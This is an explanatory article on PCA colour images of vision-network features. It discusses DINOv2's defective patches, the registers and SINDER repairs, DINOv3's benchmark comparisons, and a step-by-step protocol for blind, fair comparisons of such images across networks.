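Far fewer defective patches can determine the first component, because the variance they add only has to exceed that of the largest component of the normal patches. If that component accounts for 20% of the normal variance, seven defective patches out of 1,369 are enough. After stretching, the normal patches occupy at most 23% of the first component's range, so one colour marks mostly the defects.

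Clipping extreme scores restores their range but doesn't correct the component, because its direction was set when PCA was fitted. Scaling every patch's activation vector to length one before fitting PCA works better, as does leaving out the defective patches. However, scaling also removes the differences in length that reveal the fault, which matter when comparing networks. A separate map of the original lengths preserves them.

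Darcet and colleagues had already proposed a repair called registers, which are extra lists of numbers that the network processes alongside the patches and can use as working space. Adding registers requires retraining the network from scratch. Wang and colleagues instead fine-tuned DINOv2 on 30,000 photographs, which took about six hours on one graphics processor. Their method, SINDER, pulls each defective patch towards a weighted average of its neighbours and adjusts only the singular values of the weight matrices. The table shows segmentation scores for the original network and the two repairs. The scores in the first row come from a linear layer trained on labels, and the rest come from methods that group patches without labels.

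| Test | DINOv2 | Registers | SINDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20k, with labels | 48.8 | 49.0 | 51.1 |
| Pascal VOC, without labels | 55.8 | 48.9 | 62.9 |
| Cityscapes, without labels | 31.4 | 33.3 | 35.6 |
| Potsdam-3, without labels | 67.0 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

SINDER improved all four results. Registers also remove the large patches, but the network with registers did worse than the original on two tests. That network was trained separately, so the registers may not be the cause. *DINOv3* makes a closer comparison, between two networks with seven billion parameters after 150,000 training steps. Registers removed the abnormal patches, but the ADE20k score fell from 53.2 to 53.0. The defects are few and mostly in the background, so they may matter little to a layer that learns from labels.

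Researchers have since tried other repairs. *DINOv3* tests two changes to the attention mechanism, through which patches exchange information, but keeps registers because they worked best. It also cites two papers from 2025 that add registers without training. The DINOv3 network still has a different fault, in which a few channels have very large values in every patch. The paper recommends applying the network's final normalisation layer, which scales these channels down. Skipping this step may produce a colour image of those few channels.

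### Whether better-looking images go with better results

*DINOv3* reports segmentation scores for the four networks in its comparison, again using a linear layer on unchanged features. It also tests object discovery, in which an algorithm groups similar patches without labels. The last column gives the percentage of photographs in which the algorithm located an object correctly.

| Network | ADE20k | Cityscapes | Pascal VOC | Object discovery |
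|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 42.7 | 64.8 | 72.7 | 20.5 |
| PEspatial | 49.3 | 73.2 | 82.7 | 51.2 |
| DINOv2 | 49.5 | 75.6 | 83.1 | 55.6 |
| DINOv3 | 55.9 | 81.1 | 86.6 | 66.1 |

The network with the most praised image has the best score in every column, and *DINOv3* concludes that the scores reflect the images. But with four networks, picking the best image at random would match the scores one time in four. The people who praised the image also built the network, and they report no ratings from viewers who didn't know which network produced each image. The linear layer uses all 4,096 numbers per patch, so the DINOv3 network could have scored just as well with a less attractive image.

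Comparisons within one network are more informative. During DINOv3's training, accuracy on ImageNet kept rising, but segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps. Over the same period, similarity maps, which show how closely every patch resembles one chosen patch, became noisier. Adding an objective called Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the network, made the maps clean again. In a test of this objective, the ADE20k segmentation score rose from 50.3 to 55.7, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 88.2% to 88.0%.

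This is good evidence that a visible loss of order can accompany worse segmentation, although it comes from similarity maps, which use all channels, and not from images of three components. Such images are also a poor guide to classification, because SigLIP 2 has the lowest segmentation scores of the four but classifies ImageNet photographs slightly better than DINOv3 (89.1% against 88.4%).

Faults visible in the colour images matter more for object discovery. DINOv2 scored 55.6% on this task, below the 61.1% of a small version of the original DINO, although DINOv2 is far better at segmentation with a linear layer. *DINOv3* attributes the low score partly to the artefacts visible in DINOv2's colour images. This is plausible because the object discovery algorithm, like PCA, has no labels from which to learn which differences to ignore.

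A direct test would be to have people rank images from many networks without knowing which network produced each one, and then compare the rankings with the networks' separate scores for segmentation, object discovery and classification. I expect the rankings to agree with the segmentation and object discovery scores, but little with the classification scores.

### Convolutional versions

*DINOv3* also trains four ConvNeXt convolutional networks to imitate its large transformer. That part of the paper gives their results in a table, without colour images. Such images would be interesting because these networks differ sharply from ordinary ConvNeXts trained on labels. The smallest scores 42.7 on the ADE20k segmentation benchmark, against 24.8 for the ordinary version, but is slightly less accurate on ImageNet photographs of 256 by 256 pixels (86.6% against 87.3%). If colour images can reveal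 good segmentation features, viewers should be able to use them to tell these two networks apart.

ConvNeXt's coarse grid may be why the images were left out. Its last layer has one position for every 32 by 32 pixels, so a photograph of 512 by 512 pixels gives only 16 by 16 cells, a quarter as many as DINOv3's transformers give. *LocaLeJEPA* shows with a ResNet-50 that the method works for convolutional networks too.

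### A protocol for a fair comparison

Colours can correspond between networks if a fixed rule replaces the search for the most attractive version. Choose one network as the reference and run both on the same photographs. If the grids differ, average the scores on the finer grid down to the coarser one. Then calculate the correlation between every component of the reference and every component of the other network over all patches. With $a_i$ as the reference's scores on component $i$ and $b_j$ as the other network's on component $j$, choose the order $\pi$ and the signs $s_i$ that maximise

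$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}s_i\,\mathrm{corr}\bigl(a_i,b_{\pi(i)}\bigr)$$

Suppose the correlations are as follows:

| Reference | Other 1 | Other 2 | Other 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 (red) | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.2 |
| Component 2 (green) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Component 3 (blue) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The other network's second component, with its sign reversed, becomes red, its first becomes green, and its third stays blue. The sum is 2.3 out of a possible 3. If the best sum is close to zero, the networks' leading components describe different patterns, and no choice of colours will make the images comparable.

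The full comparison then takes these steps:

1. Draw the photographs at random before making any images, and show all of them or a random subset.
2. Use each network's last layer after its final normalisation, and scale every patch to length one. Show a map of the original lengths beside each colour image.
3. Match the grids as closely as possible, and report the grid and the photograph size for each network.
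4. Fit one PCA per network to the whole batch. Show the first three components and report the share of the variance that each explains.
5. Assign colours by the correlation rule, and use the same percentile limits for all networks.
6. Include an untrained copy of each network and, if the comparison concerns a training method, a control with equal training time.
7. Remove the names and ask viewers a specific question, such as which image separates the animal from its background more clearly.
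8. Measure the same property from all the channels, for example by labelling each patch according to its most similar labelled patches.

For the seventh step, 20 photographs are enough to detect a strong preference between two networks. A viewer with no preference would choose the same network in 15 or more of the 20 comparisons only about 4% of the time.
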